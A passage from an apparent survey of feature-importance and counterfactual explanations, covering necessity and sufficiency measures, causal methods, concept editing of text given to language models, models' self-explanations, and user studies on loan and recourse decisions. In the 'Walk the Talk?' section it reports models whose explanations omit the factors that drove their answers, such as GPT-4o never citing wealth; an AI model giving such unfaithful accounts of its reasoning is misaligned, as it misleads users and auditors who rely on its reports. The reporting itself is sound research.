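$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{gain in sufficiency from holding feature 1 alone}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{COUNTER}(x, 1).$$

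With more features, the first and last layers each get a weight of $1/n$, and the layers between them mix the two ideas. So SHAP partly measures necessity too.

### Testing the top-ranked features

Mothilal and Tan also used counterfactual generators to test the top three features from LIME and SHAP. They asked for $n$ counterfactuals for each of $N$ cases and counted how many valid, distinct ones came back:

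$$\text{Necessity}_j = \frac{\text{number found when only } j \text{ may change}}{nN},$$

$$\text{Sufficiency}_j = \frac{\text{number found when all may change} - \text{number found when } j \text{ may not}}{nN}.$$

The experiments used the same generators and datasets as the comparison of rankings, with $n$ between one and eight. On German-Credit, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. When the generators could change only the features outside the top three, they still found counterfactuals almost 100% of the time. Sufficiency was near zero on German-Credit and Adult-Income. On LendingClub, where the loan grade dominates, changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual, but with DiCE even that feature's sufficiency stayed below 20%.

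The paper concludes that top-ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. But its first comparison is between one feature and the other 17 outside the top three, and a large group has many more ways to flip a decision. Every feature in our loan example fails the same test. Changing income, debt, history or savings alone never brings approval, while changing the other three together does, so the test can't distinguish a good ranking of these features from a bad one. The researchers also let the top three change together, which raised their necessity but still left it below 100% when they asked for more than one counterfactual. A fairer test would compare the top three with other groups of three.

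Another problem is that asking for several distinct counterfactuals limits the necessity scores of features with few possible values. When $n$ is eight, a yes-or-no feature's necessity can't exceed 1/8, because it has only one alternative value. The loan grade has seven levels and therefore six alternatives, so its necessity can't exceed 6/8.

The sufficiency measure has a more basic flaw. It depends on whether a search can find any counterfactual without changing the feature, which is much easier than changing most outcomes. In the loan example, a good search always finds a way to approval with any one feature held fixed, so all four features get a sufficiency of zero. Yet holding any one of them at its worse value keeps at least 84% of random applicants refused. A score near zero on German-Credit may only mean that no single feature guarantees the decision. The measure can also rise because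 a generator fails. On LendingClub, Wachter and colleagues' search had trouble finding several distinct counterfactuals with the top feature fixed, which made the feature look more sufficient. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) applies the same measures to prospect risking, the assessment of possible drilling sites, so these problems affect its results too.

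Features that LIME and SHAP ranked higher generally had higher necessity too, but hardly differed in sufficiency from lower-ranked ones. This finding counts against the paper's own interpretation. In the hospital data, however, changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second, because in 26% of cases the third was the severity level that a nurse had assigned to the patient.

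### Scoring whole sets

Watson and colleagues score sets of features instead of single ones. Their method, LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency), uses two probabilities. For a condition $c$, such as having better income and lower debt, and an outcome $y$,

$$PS(c, y) = P(y \mid c), \qquad PN(c, y) = P(c \mid y).$$

The first is the share of people meeting the condition who get the outcome. The second is the share of people with the outcome who meet the condition. This second measure is a different kind of necessity from the one above, because it asks how many routes to the outcome go through the condition. For approval among past applicants, the scores are:

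| Better values of | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 1 | 0.36 |
| Income and history | 1 | 0.43 |
| Debt, history and savings | 1 | 0.54 |
| Income alone | 0.80 | 0.57 |

LENS lists the smallest sets whose sufficiency reaches a threshold, and reports how much of the outcome they cover together. With the threshold at 1, it returns our applicant's three flip sets, which together cover everyone who got a loan, with the longest set covering the most people.

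With the threshold at 0.8, income alone qualifies and replaces the two pairs that contain it. But a higher income alone wouldn't get our applicant a loan. It works for 80% of past applicants because they also have lower debt or a better history. LENS depends on the population in the same way as SHAP. Watson and colleagues let the user choose the population, which can be restricted to altered versions of one applicant.

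They compared LENS with SHAP on German credit data and spam emails. For each set size from one to nine features, they measured the sufficiency of SHAP's top features and of the best set that LENS found. LENS scored higher at every size. This was expected because LENS chooses sets by their sufficiency, but the gap shows that the features with the highest individual scores don't necessarily form the best set. LENS checks every subset of features, which is impractical when there are many features. The researchers suggest grouping the raw inputs first, and for emails they used parts such as the sender and the subject line.

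*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) looks for one set that is both sufficient and necessary. Let $f_S(x)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest vary, and let $\bar{S}$ be the features outside $S$. The method looks for the set of limited size that minimises

$$\alpha\,\bigl|f(x) - f_S(x)\bigr| + (1-\alpha)\,\bigl|f_{\bar{S}}(x) - f_\emptyset(x)\bigr|.$$

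The first term is small if keeping $S$ preserves the output. The second is small if removing $S$ returns the output to its overall average, which is a stricter condition than flipping the decision. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms.

For the applicant's points, the two terms are equal because the score is a plain sum, so the part $S$ leaves unexplained is exactly what the other features contribute. The best pair is therefore history and debt for any $\alpha$, which SHAP also ranks highest when applied to the points.

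Each of the four fixing sets is a pair of features that guarantees the refusal, so sufficiency alone can't distinguish them. The second term is 0.16 for {income, history}, 0.18 for {income, debt}, and 0.28 for the other two. Adding necessity therefore selects {income, history}, but it doesn't rank either feature above the other.

The paper tested the idea on brain scans with several haemorrhages. A small sufficient set marked one or two of them, which were enough for the model to detect bleeding. A necessary set had to include at least part of every haemorrhage. On 20 such scans, standard attribution methods often found sufficient sets but never necessary ones. The same happened with 100 photographs of smiling celebrities. The sufficient set covered only the mouth, and when a program redrew the mouth to match the rest of the face, the smile came back. When the program redrew the necessary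 set, which also included the eyes and dimples, half of the faces had no smile.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Mothilal and Tan's near-zero sufficiency, because the tests differ. The image study measured whether a whole set preserves the average output, while Mothilal and Tan tested whether fixing one feature stops a search from finding any counterfactual.

### When features cause one another

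So far, changing one feature has left the others alone. In real life, a better income may help someone pay off debts or save more. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, include such effects in a system called LEWIS. It needs a causal diagram, which shows which features influence which others. For a better value $x$ and a worse value $x'$, it calculates three scores within a chosen group of people $k$:

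$$\text{NEC} = P(\text{refused if } x' \mid x, \text{approved}, k),$$

$$\text{SUF} = P(\text{approved if } x \mid x', \text{refused}, k),$$

$$\text{NESUF} = P(\text{approved if } x \text{ and refused if } x' \mid k).$$

"If" here means setting the feature to that value and letting the features it affects change too. In one of the paper's examples, Maeve's loan application failed. The purpose of the loan has a sufficiency of 28%, meaning that Maeve would have had a 28% chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture. Irrfan got a loan, and credit history has a necessity of 53%, meaning that Irrfan would have had a 53% chance of refusal with a worse history.

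In the loan example the features are independent, and the scores across all past applicants are:

| Feature | NEC | SUF | NESUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Debt | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| History | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Savings | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Income ranks first on all three. LEWIS sets income directly to the better value, so the rarity of that value doesn't lower income's score as it does in RESP. These scores are for the population, however, and for our applicant alone, the sufficiency of each feature is still zero.

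A causal link would change that. Suppose a better income leads this applicant to pay off enough debt in 70% of cases. Then better income has a sufficiency of 0.7, because both changes together bring exactly 60 points. Lower debt still has a sufficiency of zero, because paying off debt doesn't raise income. Income now ranks first for this applicant, although the lender's model hasn't changed.

LEWIS can also score attributes that the model doesn't use as inputs. Galhotra and colleagues mention a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of an online shop that set prices according to how close customers lived to competitors' stores. The pricing algorithm didn't use income, but it discriminated against people on lower incomes, who tended to live further from those stores.

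In a test on artificial credit data, age and sex affected the outcome only through account status and savings. SHAP scored both close to zero, while LEWIS scored them close to their true causal effects. The test shows that LEWIS estimates its own quantity well, but not that SHAP was wrong, because the model made little direct use of age or sex. Galhotra and colleagues call non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency "incorrect and misleading". Watson and colleagues object that this conflicts with many ordinary uses of the words. Their objection is convincing here because an engineer checking which columns a model uses needs the direct effect, while someone investigating discrimination or planning to change jobs also needs the indirect ones.

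To estimate exact scores from data, LEWIS assumes that improving a feature never turns an approval into a refusal. Without this assumption, it gives only upper and lower bounds on the scores. In the artificial data, moderate violations left the scores within 5% of their true values and the ranking unchanged. A wrong causal diagram is probably a greater danger. For the real datasets, the researchers took their diagrams from earlier papers or assumed one. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) combines LEWIS with algorithms that infer the diagram from data, and applies the combined method to credit ratings.

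Causal links also change the advice an applicant gets. Watson and colleagues ran LENS on a 23-year-old man whom a model had classed as a bad credit risk. When they treated the features as independent, the options included a more highly skilled job, a shorter loan, or being 65 and owning a home. When they let each change affect the other features, the option scored as easiest was to be 24, with a difficulty of 0.07 compared with 1 for the new job. In their causal model, changing features such as age and housing also changes the features that depend on them. But they set the sufficiency threshold to zero for this example, so an option could be listed even if it seldom worked. Another option was to be female, which may interest an auditor but doesn't help the applicant.

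*Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) finds that a strong cause of a rare event is usually necessary for it but can have very low sufficiency. Suppose a model flags 1 in 100,000 applications with matching addresses as fraud, but 1 in 100 with a mismatched address, and that a mismatch never prevents a flag. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, the mismatch has a necessity of 0.999 for the flagged applications that have it, but a sufficiency of only about 0.01. A ranking by sufficiency could therefore give a low rank to the feature that best explains the flag. For time series, *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) combines necessity and sufficiency in one measure, the probability that keeping certain stretches of the data preserves the prediction and removing them changes it.

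A joint measure can give a positive score to a feature that had no way to affect the result. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which gender and credit are possible causes of a decision, and a failed check has blocked the path from credit to the outcome. The joint probability depends on what would happen if credit were different, but it doesn't hold the failed check fixed, so credit can get a positive score.

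## Ranking words and concepts by editing the text given to a language model

The loan models so far took a row of values as input, and each value was a feature. If a language model instead decides based on a letter from the applicant, someone first has to choose the features. The smallest candidates are *tokens*, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides its input. The broadest are *concepts*, such as the applicant's income, which a letter can express in many ways.

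Tokens are hard to change separately. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) give the example of a review calling an item "neither affordable, nor of good quality". In the counterfactual, "both" replaces "neither" and "and" replaces "nor". Undoing only the first replacement leaves the ungrammatical "neither affordable, and of good quality". Scores that depend on such mixtures partly measure how the model responds to ungrammatical text.

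Concepts avoid this problem, but they overlap. Suppose our applicant's letter says "I earn £19,000 as a part-time cleaner", and a program rewrites it with an income of £45,000. A fluent rewrite will probably change the job too, because few part-time cleaners earn that much. If the model then approves the loan, the reason could be the income, the occupation or the working hours.

### Scoring the words that changed

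A counterfactual text may change dozens of tokens, and equal credit for all of them tells a reader little. Bhan and colleagues therefore proposed *counterfactual feature importance*, which scores each token change between a text and its counterfactual. A simple way to compute it, according to *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024), is to use Integrated Gradients with the original text as the baseline. Language models represent each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so a calculation can move gradually from the old token to the new one. If $x$ is the original text, $c$ is the counterfactual and $f$ is the classifier's score, the change at position $i$ gets

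$$\phi_i = (c_i - x_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x + t(c - x)\bigr)\,dt.$$

The scores add up to $f(c) - f(x)$, as CounterShapley's do. All the tokens change together, as in Belahcen and Mussard's limit, so the method doesn't use sentences with only some of the words replaced. But a point halfway between "neither" and "both" isn't a word, so the model's output there may mean little. The method also requires access to the model's gradients and a clear match between old and new tokens, which is hard to establish when a rewrite adds or drops words.

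Bhan and colleagues' other version takes its scores from the search that produced the counterfactual. A token change scores highly if it sharply reduced the loss, the quantity the search tries to minimise. Like the greedy method's scores, these can depend on the order of the changes.

The 2024 paper uses token-change scores to make toxic comments harmless. A program finds the toxic words, replaces them, and then restarts the search using the ranking from these scores as a guide, which helps shorten the counterfactual and keep more of the original content.

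### Measuring the effect of one concept

Researchers can rank concepts by editing the text to alter one concept at a time and recording how the model's answers change. *CEBaB* (2022), an early benchmark, covered four concepts in short restaurant reviews edited by people. Language models now do most of this editing.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and write the edited versions. Some edits replace a concept's value, for example by swapping two people's genders. Others remove the information so that a reader can no longer tell. The researchers collected 50 answers to each version and measured the effect of concept $C$ as

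$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c'} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\bigr), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Here $Y$ is the model's answer, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question after the concept's value changes from $c$ to $c'$, and $n$ is the number of new values. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the edit leaves the distribution of answers unchanged and grows the more the edit changes it.

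In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. After the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. The divergence for this edit is $0.70\ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30\ln(0.30/0.74) \approx 0.42$. This shows that gender affected the choice, but it doesn't show which gender benefited. None of the model's explanations mentioned gender.

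Estimates from 50 answers are noisy, so the method pools information across questions with a Bayesian hierarchical model. It treats related concepts, such as race and gender, as having effects of similar size throughout a dataset, though the direction may differ from question to question. The researchers then compared each concept's effect with how often the language model's explanations implied that it mattered. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man is asking for help with measurements, the rich man is checking the oven, and the language model is asked which of them is incompetent.

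| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect, mentions | GPT-4o: effect, mentions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect, mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |

Wealth had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o's answers, but the model's explanations never cited it. When the question mentioned the men's wealth, all three models nearly always answered "undetermined". When an edit removed it, both GPT models often picked the man asking for help, so mentioning wealth seems to trigger a cautious refusal. Another edit tested for bias by swapping the men's wealth, and GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when he was rich. A single effect score for wealth combines caution and bias, which an auditor would want to tell apart.

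Over 30 questions from this social-bias benchmark, the correlation between effects and mentions was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, the correlations were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The 90% intervals are all about 0.6 wide and overlap heavily, so the apparent advantage of GPT-3.5, the oldest model, is uncertain.

One medical question concerned a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. The patient's mental status on arrival affected Claude's answers most, with a score of 0.32, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned the vital signs, which scored 0.07. Matton and colleagues describe a similar pattern for GPT-4o, although mental status scored only 0.04 there, which was one of the largest effects. Without pooling, two batches of 50 answers to the same four-option question would differ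 by about 0.06 on average if all four options were common. This noise is smaller with pooling or when answers rarely vary, but a ranking based on differences between 0.02 and 0.04 is still not very reliable.

Editing one concept at a time measures necessity, so it can miss concepts that matter only in combination. Necessity was zero for all four of our loan applicant's features, for example. Editing one concept can also miss overlapping evidence. If both the job title and the stated income suggest low pay, removing only one may not change the model's answer. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest editing several together.

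### Edits that change other concepts

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested whether concepts can be ranked correctly by editing texts. They wrote a causal model for each of three kinds of text: CVs, medical self-reports and interviews with nurses. In the CV model, for instance, gender influences education and work experience. GPT-4o wrote each text from a set of concept values, an invented author and a template. To make a reference counterfactual, the researchers changed one concept, updated the concepts it influences, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same author and template. They turned off random sampling because otherwise the two texts would also differ by chance.

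*Order-faithfulness* is the share of comparisons in which a method puts two concept changes in the same order as the reference effects do. On average over five models and the three datasets, having a language model edit the original text scored 0.49, and the best method scored 0.74. Guessing would score about 0.5 if there were no ties. The best method looks for an existing text that has the new concept value and otherwise resembles the original, instead of editing the original, and uses a model trained on the same task to judge the resemblance.

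Even good edits could have scored low, because the reference effect of gender includes its effects through education and work experience. A perfect edit that changed only gender would therefore give a different result. The editing prompt allowed education and work experience to change as a consequence, but the editor had to guess how. The results for whole datasets look better. In each of the three examples for which the paper lists the top concepts, the edited texts gave two of the correct top three.

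The reference texts also show how sensitive each model is to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that language models used without task-specific training respond less to demographic details, and attribute this to safety training. GPT-4o fits this pattern on CVs, but in the interviews it was more sensitive to race than any of the other four models.

Another approach tries to cancel the errors that rewriting introduces. *RATE* (2024) estimates how an attribute of a chatbot's reply, such as positive sentiment, affects the score that a reward model gives the reply. If the rewriter also corrects the grammar, comparing the original reply with its rewrite would include the effect of that correction. The method therefore rewrites the rewrite to restore the attribute, and compares the two rewrites, which should both have the corrected grammar. This cancels changes that the rewriter makes every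 time, but not changes that accompany the attribute. If the rewriter turns the cleaner into a manager when it raises their income, and back into a cleaner when it lowers it, the two rewrites still differ in occupation.

In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) filter the edits instead. Their program keeps an edit only if the target concept changes as intended and no more than one or two other listed concepts change. Otherwise, it sends the model a description of the problem and tries again, up to five times. In the paper's example, a patient has a strong headache that gets worse in the light. The edit removes the sensitivity to light but adds that the headache began that morning. The filter can't catch this if the time of onset isn't on the list of concepts. The same model writes and judges the edits, so it may overlook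 its own mistakes.

### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

A user can also ask a language model what would have changed its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked the replies of seven models that predicted income, house prices or heart disease from two to four features. They ran each model on every combination of feature values, 1,600 to 1,936 per dataset, so they knew the closest input that would change any given prediction.

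When asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but changed far too much. OpenAI's o3 always gave a working counterfactual, but it overshot the closest one by 16% of the dataset's full span on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, it gave the largest value of every feature in 46% of cases. Counting how often each feature changes in answers like these would give every feature nearly the same score.

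When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models changed too little. On the income data, the average share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all datasets, the models found the closest counterfactual 15% of the time, up from 3%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

Random variation explains little of this. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways and had Llama 3.3 70B answer each version with random sampling turned on. Its predictions varied only near the boundary, and 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 wordings. The reasoning models could also compare distances almost perfectly. But in 30 reasoning traces from one of them, DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer to the edited input. Telling the model to make this prediction raised its success rate on house prices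 only from 21% to 23%.

Results on ordinary text vary more. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models on six datasets. On mathematics problems, most models reached the target answer less than 10% of the time. In one example, Llama had to revise a problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and Llama answered 26.

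On census-based income predictions, Llama 3.3 70B's edits reached the target 67% of the time, and the successful edits changed about 9% of the text. The success rate rose to 99% when the earlier conversation remained visible while the model judged its own edit, apparently because that conversation included the target answer. Only a test in a fresh conversation is therefore informative.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to succeed more often, but their figures for Llama on this task show the opposite, with the 8B model succeeding 6% of the time. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models and also found that larger models did better. With a plain prompt, the smallest Llama model's edits to film reviews changed its verdict 3% of the time, compared with 82% for the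 largest. For Qwen, the figures were 17% and 94%. The two largest models' edits changed about 12% and 22% of the text.

These success rates are much higher than those Mayne and colleagues found for minimal edits, probably because replacing "dull" with "engaging" is easier than finding a numerical threshold. Kalyvas and colleagues couldn't check whether a smaller edit would have worked. In their sample prompt, the model replaces all three criticisms of a film at once, so the result doesn't show whether replacing one would have been enough. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

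### Asking one model for both

A few studies ask the same model for both its most important words and a counterfactual. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, did this in separate conversations so that neither answer could influence the other. To compare the two answers, they gave equal scores to every token the model had named as important, and equal scores to every token the counterfactual changed. Features in a single flip set get equal credit in the same way.

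For one film review, Llama 3 picked the phrase "Alas, these are only hints" as the most important. Its counterfactual replaced just two of those five words, "Alas" and "only". On food-recall notices, the key phrases the models picked clearly correlated with the words that experts had marked, and so did the words changed in Llama 3's counterfactuals. Agreement with experts is a weak test here, because the models were poor at classifying the notices. If a model picks the wrong hazard, an accurate explanation of its choice should differ from the experts' explanation of the right one.

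Tan and colleagues tested whether seeing a counterfactual helps a model choose the key words in a review. They blanked out the chosen words and asked the model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment would flip. If the model's verdict on the new review changed, the words passed. In effect, this checks whether the chosen words contain a flip set. For GPT-4o's single top word in medium-length film reviews, the pass rate was 62% without a counterfactual and 69% with one. On short product reviews, it was 69% either way. Each dataset had only 100 reviews, so the gain on film reviews was seven reviews. The researchers didn't test random words for comparison, and filling almost any gap in a short review with a suitable phrase might flip the verdict.

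Kalyvas and colleagues reversed the order by having the model first list the words behind its verdict, then letting it change only those. They report that this made the edits less likely to flip the verdict, but the flip rate was higher than with the plain prompt in 11 of their 20 settings and lower in nine. It fell on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models, which suggests that these models' lists sometimes left out words that had to change.

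Each of these rankings comes from a single answer, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that both a model's answer and its explanation can vary between runs on the same input. Tan and colleagues suggest asking for the top words many times and scoring each word by how often it appears. This applies change frequency to the model's own lists and would give a graded ranking. They didn't test it, because they used the setting that minimises random variation. Repetition also can't correct a consistent omission, such as GPT-4o leaving out wealth.

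Self-explanations still contain some information about how a model behaves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models' accuracy in predicting a model's behaviour was 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points higher when they had read its explanation.

The strongest evidence that a model can rank its own features comes from *Self-Interpretability* (2025), because the researchers knew the correct weights. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between options such as condos or loans, using randomly generated weights for attributes such as natural light and quiet surroundings. The models could then accurately report how much weight they gave each attribute. Further training made the reports more accurate, including for decisions the researchers hadn't taught them to make.

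## What people and credit rules need from each form

A person's goal determines whether they need a list of changes or a set of scores. A rejected applicant wants a different result next time, while a loan officer wants to know when to overrule the model. Researchers have tested explanations for both uses and have also asked people which explanation they like. The results often differ, so a finding about one use is weak evidence about another.

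### Getting a different result next time

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports the experiment closest to our applicant's situation. Participants played career counsellors helping students who had failed to get an internship. Each student's résumé showed zero to five stars for each of four skills, and a hidden model added up the stars with a different weight for each skill.

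Participants read feedback from a supposed hiring manager, then chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. Each course added one star to one skill. The feedback was a counterfactual (the closest résumé the model would accept) in half of the tasks and an ordered list of the three most important skills in the rest. Because the students were short of money, participants earned a larger bonus if their plan worked sooner.

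The program that produced the explanations had no information about the timetable, so the courses in the counterfactual sometimes fitted into two semesters and sometimes took three, even when a different set would have fitted into two. The table gives the results for the 100 participants who passed the attention checks.

| Measure | Counterfactual | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that got the student accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
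| Average semesters when the counterfactual suited the timetable | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Average semesters when it didn't | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred this form | 74% | 26% |

The similar acceptance rates are surprising, because copying the counterfactual always worked and the ordered list contained no target. Participants who failed with counterfactuals must have departed from them. Most participants followed them closely, even when that meant an extra semester. With the ordered list, more participants noticed the timetable and switched to a skill they could improve sooner.

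However, the task suited an ordered list unusually well. Every course took the same effort and added one star, and the skills were ordered by the model's own weights, so a course in a higher-ranked skill always raised the score more. A loan applicant has no such common unit for comparing income with credit history.

In a second experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues added the size of each skill's importance to the list, but this brought no significant improvement. In a third, they showed two counterfactuals instead of one. More students were accepted than with the ordered list, but when the timetable was awkward, the successful plans still took longer than those made with the list. Seven combinations of courses could succeed, so two counterfactuals left out most of them. Participants liked the ordered list least in all three experiments, although it led to the fastest plans under the awkward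 timetable.

### Knowing when to overrule the model

A loan officer's main difficulty is that the model may be wrong. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications each. Some saw only the application, and some also saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Others saw all of this plus an explanation. One group's explanation was a SHAP chart, and another's was three counterfactuals from DiCE. The model was right on only five of the eight applications, although its accuracy on test data was 83%.

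Neither explanation clearly improved people's decisions. The estimated gains in accuracy were similar, with log-odds of 0.34 for SHAP and 0.39 for counterfactuals, and neither met the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The abstract nevertheless reports that counterfactuals improved accuracy and made people rely more on the model when it was right. Both claims come from a later analysis that separated the model's right and wrong predictions.

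On the usual reading of the coefficients, that analysis gives a different result. Counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the model was wrong, but by only 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03 when it was right. If the effect is real, counterfactuals mainly helped people reject bad advice. Similarly, in a study by Lee and Chew, which Upadhyay and colleagues cite, clinicians and lay people followed wrong AI assessments less often with counterfactuals than with feature-based explanations. But in a qualitative study by Yacoby and colleagues, judges first misread counterfactuals about pre-trial risk and then ignored them.

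Cau and Spano's participants also found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP charts. One said that going through the scenarios helped show which attributes were more important. This participant was in effect estimating by eye how often each feature changed, but three counterfactuals are far too few to rank the applications' eleven features.

Scores may be more useful to people who already know the subject. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared giving people no explanation with giving them feature importance, feature contributions (scores for the individual case), similar cases or counterfactuals. In one task, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and in another, 561 people predicted whether an area's main tree was spruce or fir. Each person made 32 predictions, first alone and then again after seeing the model's.

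*Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* sets three aims for an explanation: to help people understand the model, recognise when it is uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. Feature contributions met more of these aims when people knew more about the subject, even for a complex model. When people knew little about it, many of the explanations met none.

### Predicting what the model will do

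People who understand a model should be able to predict its output, but explanations have not helped much with this. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, split 236 people into four groups and asked them to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. One group got no explanation and another got SHAP scores. A third got a single counterfactual, describing how the house would have to differ for the model to value it at 50,000 less, and the fourth got one with a range of values for each feature.

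For the first 20 houses, all participants could see the model's valuation. Only the group with ranges estimated the true prices significantly better than the group with no explanation. For the next 20, they had to estimate both the true price and the model's valuation before seeing either. No group was significantly better than another at either task.

In the last part, participants chose between the model's estimate and their own for 30 more houses. When they could see all ten features, the group with ranges chose the model's estimate more often than the group without explanations. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the features.

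The three groups given explanations didn't differ significantly from one another in their price estimates, so Röber and colleagues go too far in concluding that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations for both understanding and trust. The estimates also partly measure how closely people followed the valuation they were shown. Predicting unseen valuations is a better test of understanding, and no explanation helped people do this.

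Psychologists have more often compared counterfactuals with causal explanations, which name a factor behind a decision without scoring it. According to Upadhyay and colleagues' summary, Warren and colleagues found that counterfactuals helped people predict an AI's decisions better than no explanation did, but no better than causal explanations. Celar and Byrne used the same task and found that counterfactuals improved people's own decisions more than causal explanations did. Neither study tested a ranking. Keane and colleagues surveyed over 100 methods for generating counterfactuals and found that researchers had tested only 21% of them with users.

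### Which form people like

In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) studied only preference. They asked 216 people, and then another 960, to choose between a counterfactual explanation of a decision about a fictional consumer and an explanation that ranked features by importance.

For targeted advertisements and approved loans, people preferred a ranking of the features that had led to the decision. For refused loans, there was no significant difference between the forms. One likely reason is that a refused applicant can learn from a counterfactual how to get a loan, while a successful one can learn only how they could have lost it.

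Meulemeester and colleagues cite consumers' preference for importance scores as a reason to draw charts of counterfactuals, and repeat the suggestion that consumers prefer the scores because counterfactuals lack charts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the counterfactuals for refused loans had no charts either. Ramon and colleagues list other differences that may matter, such as the double negatives that counterfactuals often contain. Their respondents also generally preferred explanations with six features to ones with three, although most counterfactual searches try to keep the list short.

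In a study of smart homes, preferences again depended on the situation. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, showed 17 people causal and counterfactual explanations of why a device had behaved unexpectedly. Participants preferred the causal explanations when they were short of time and the counterfactual ones when they wanted to fix the problem.

### Which changes people find feasible

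Two recent studies show how much people differ over which changes they would accept. Both cover only counterfactuals, so they can't show whether importance scores would work better.

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, gave 20 people 20 refused loan applications, each with two possible sets of changes. One set was closer to the original application, and the other was easier to make according to the researchers' estimates of how hard each feature was to change. People chose the closer set about 64% of the time and the easier set 36%. Because the researchers deliberately picked pairs on which the two measures disagreed, these percentages don't show how well either measure works in general.

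One participant said they would rather move from a private-sector job to a government job than borrow less. Two participants ranked five features by how willing they were to change them. Both put loan amount at the same end, but one put credit score next to it and the other put credit score at the opposite end. In a follow-up with 41 people, the researchers estimated how hard each person found each change and the largest change that person would accept. A model using both estimates predicted 84% of people's choices.

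Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals. The best predictors of satisfaction were whether the changes seemed feasible and whether people believed the changes would bring the desired result. The other five qualities people rated explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction on their own. But the same people rated both satisfaction and the qualities, so someone who liked an explanation may have given it high marks throughout.

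A lender that ranks changes by difficulty therefore has to ask the applicant how hard each one is, or guess. A higher income might be the easiest change for an applicant who has just received a job offer, although we treated it as the hardest in our loan example.

### Principal reasons and key factors

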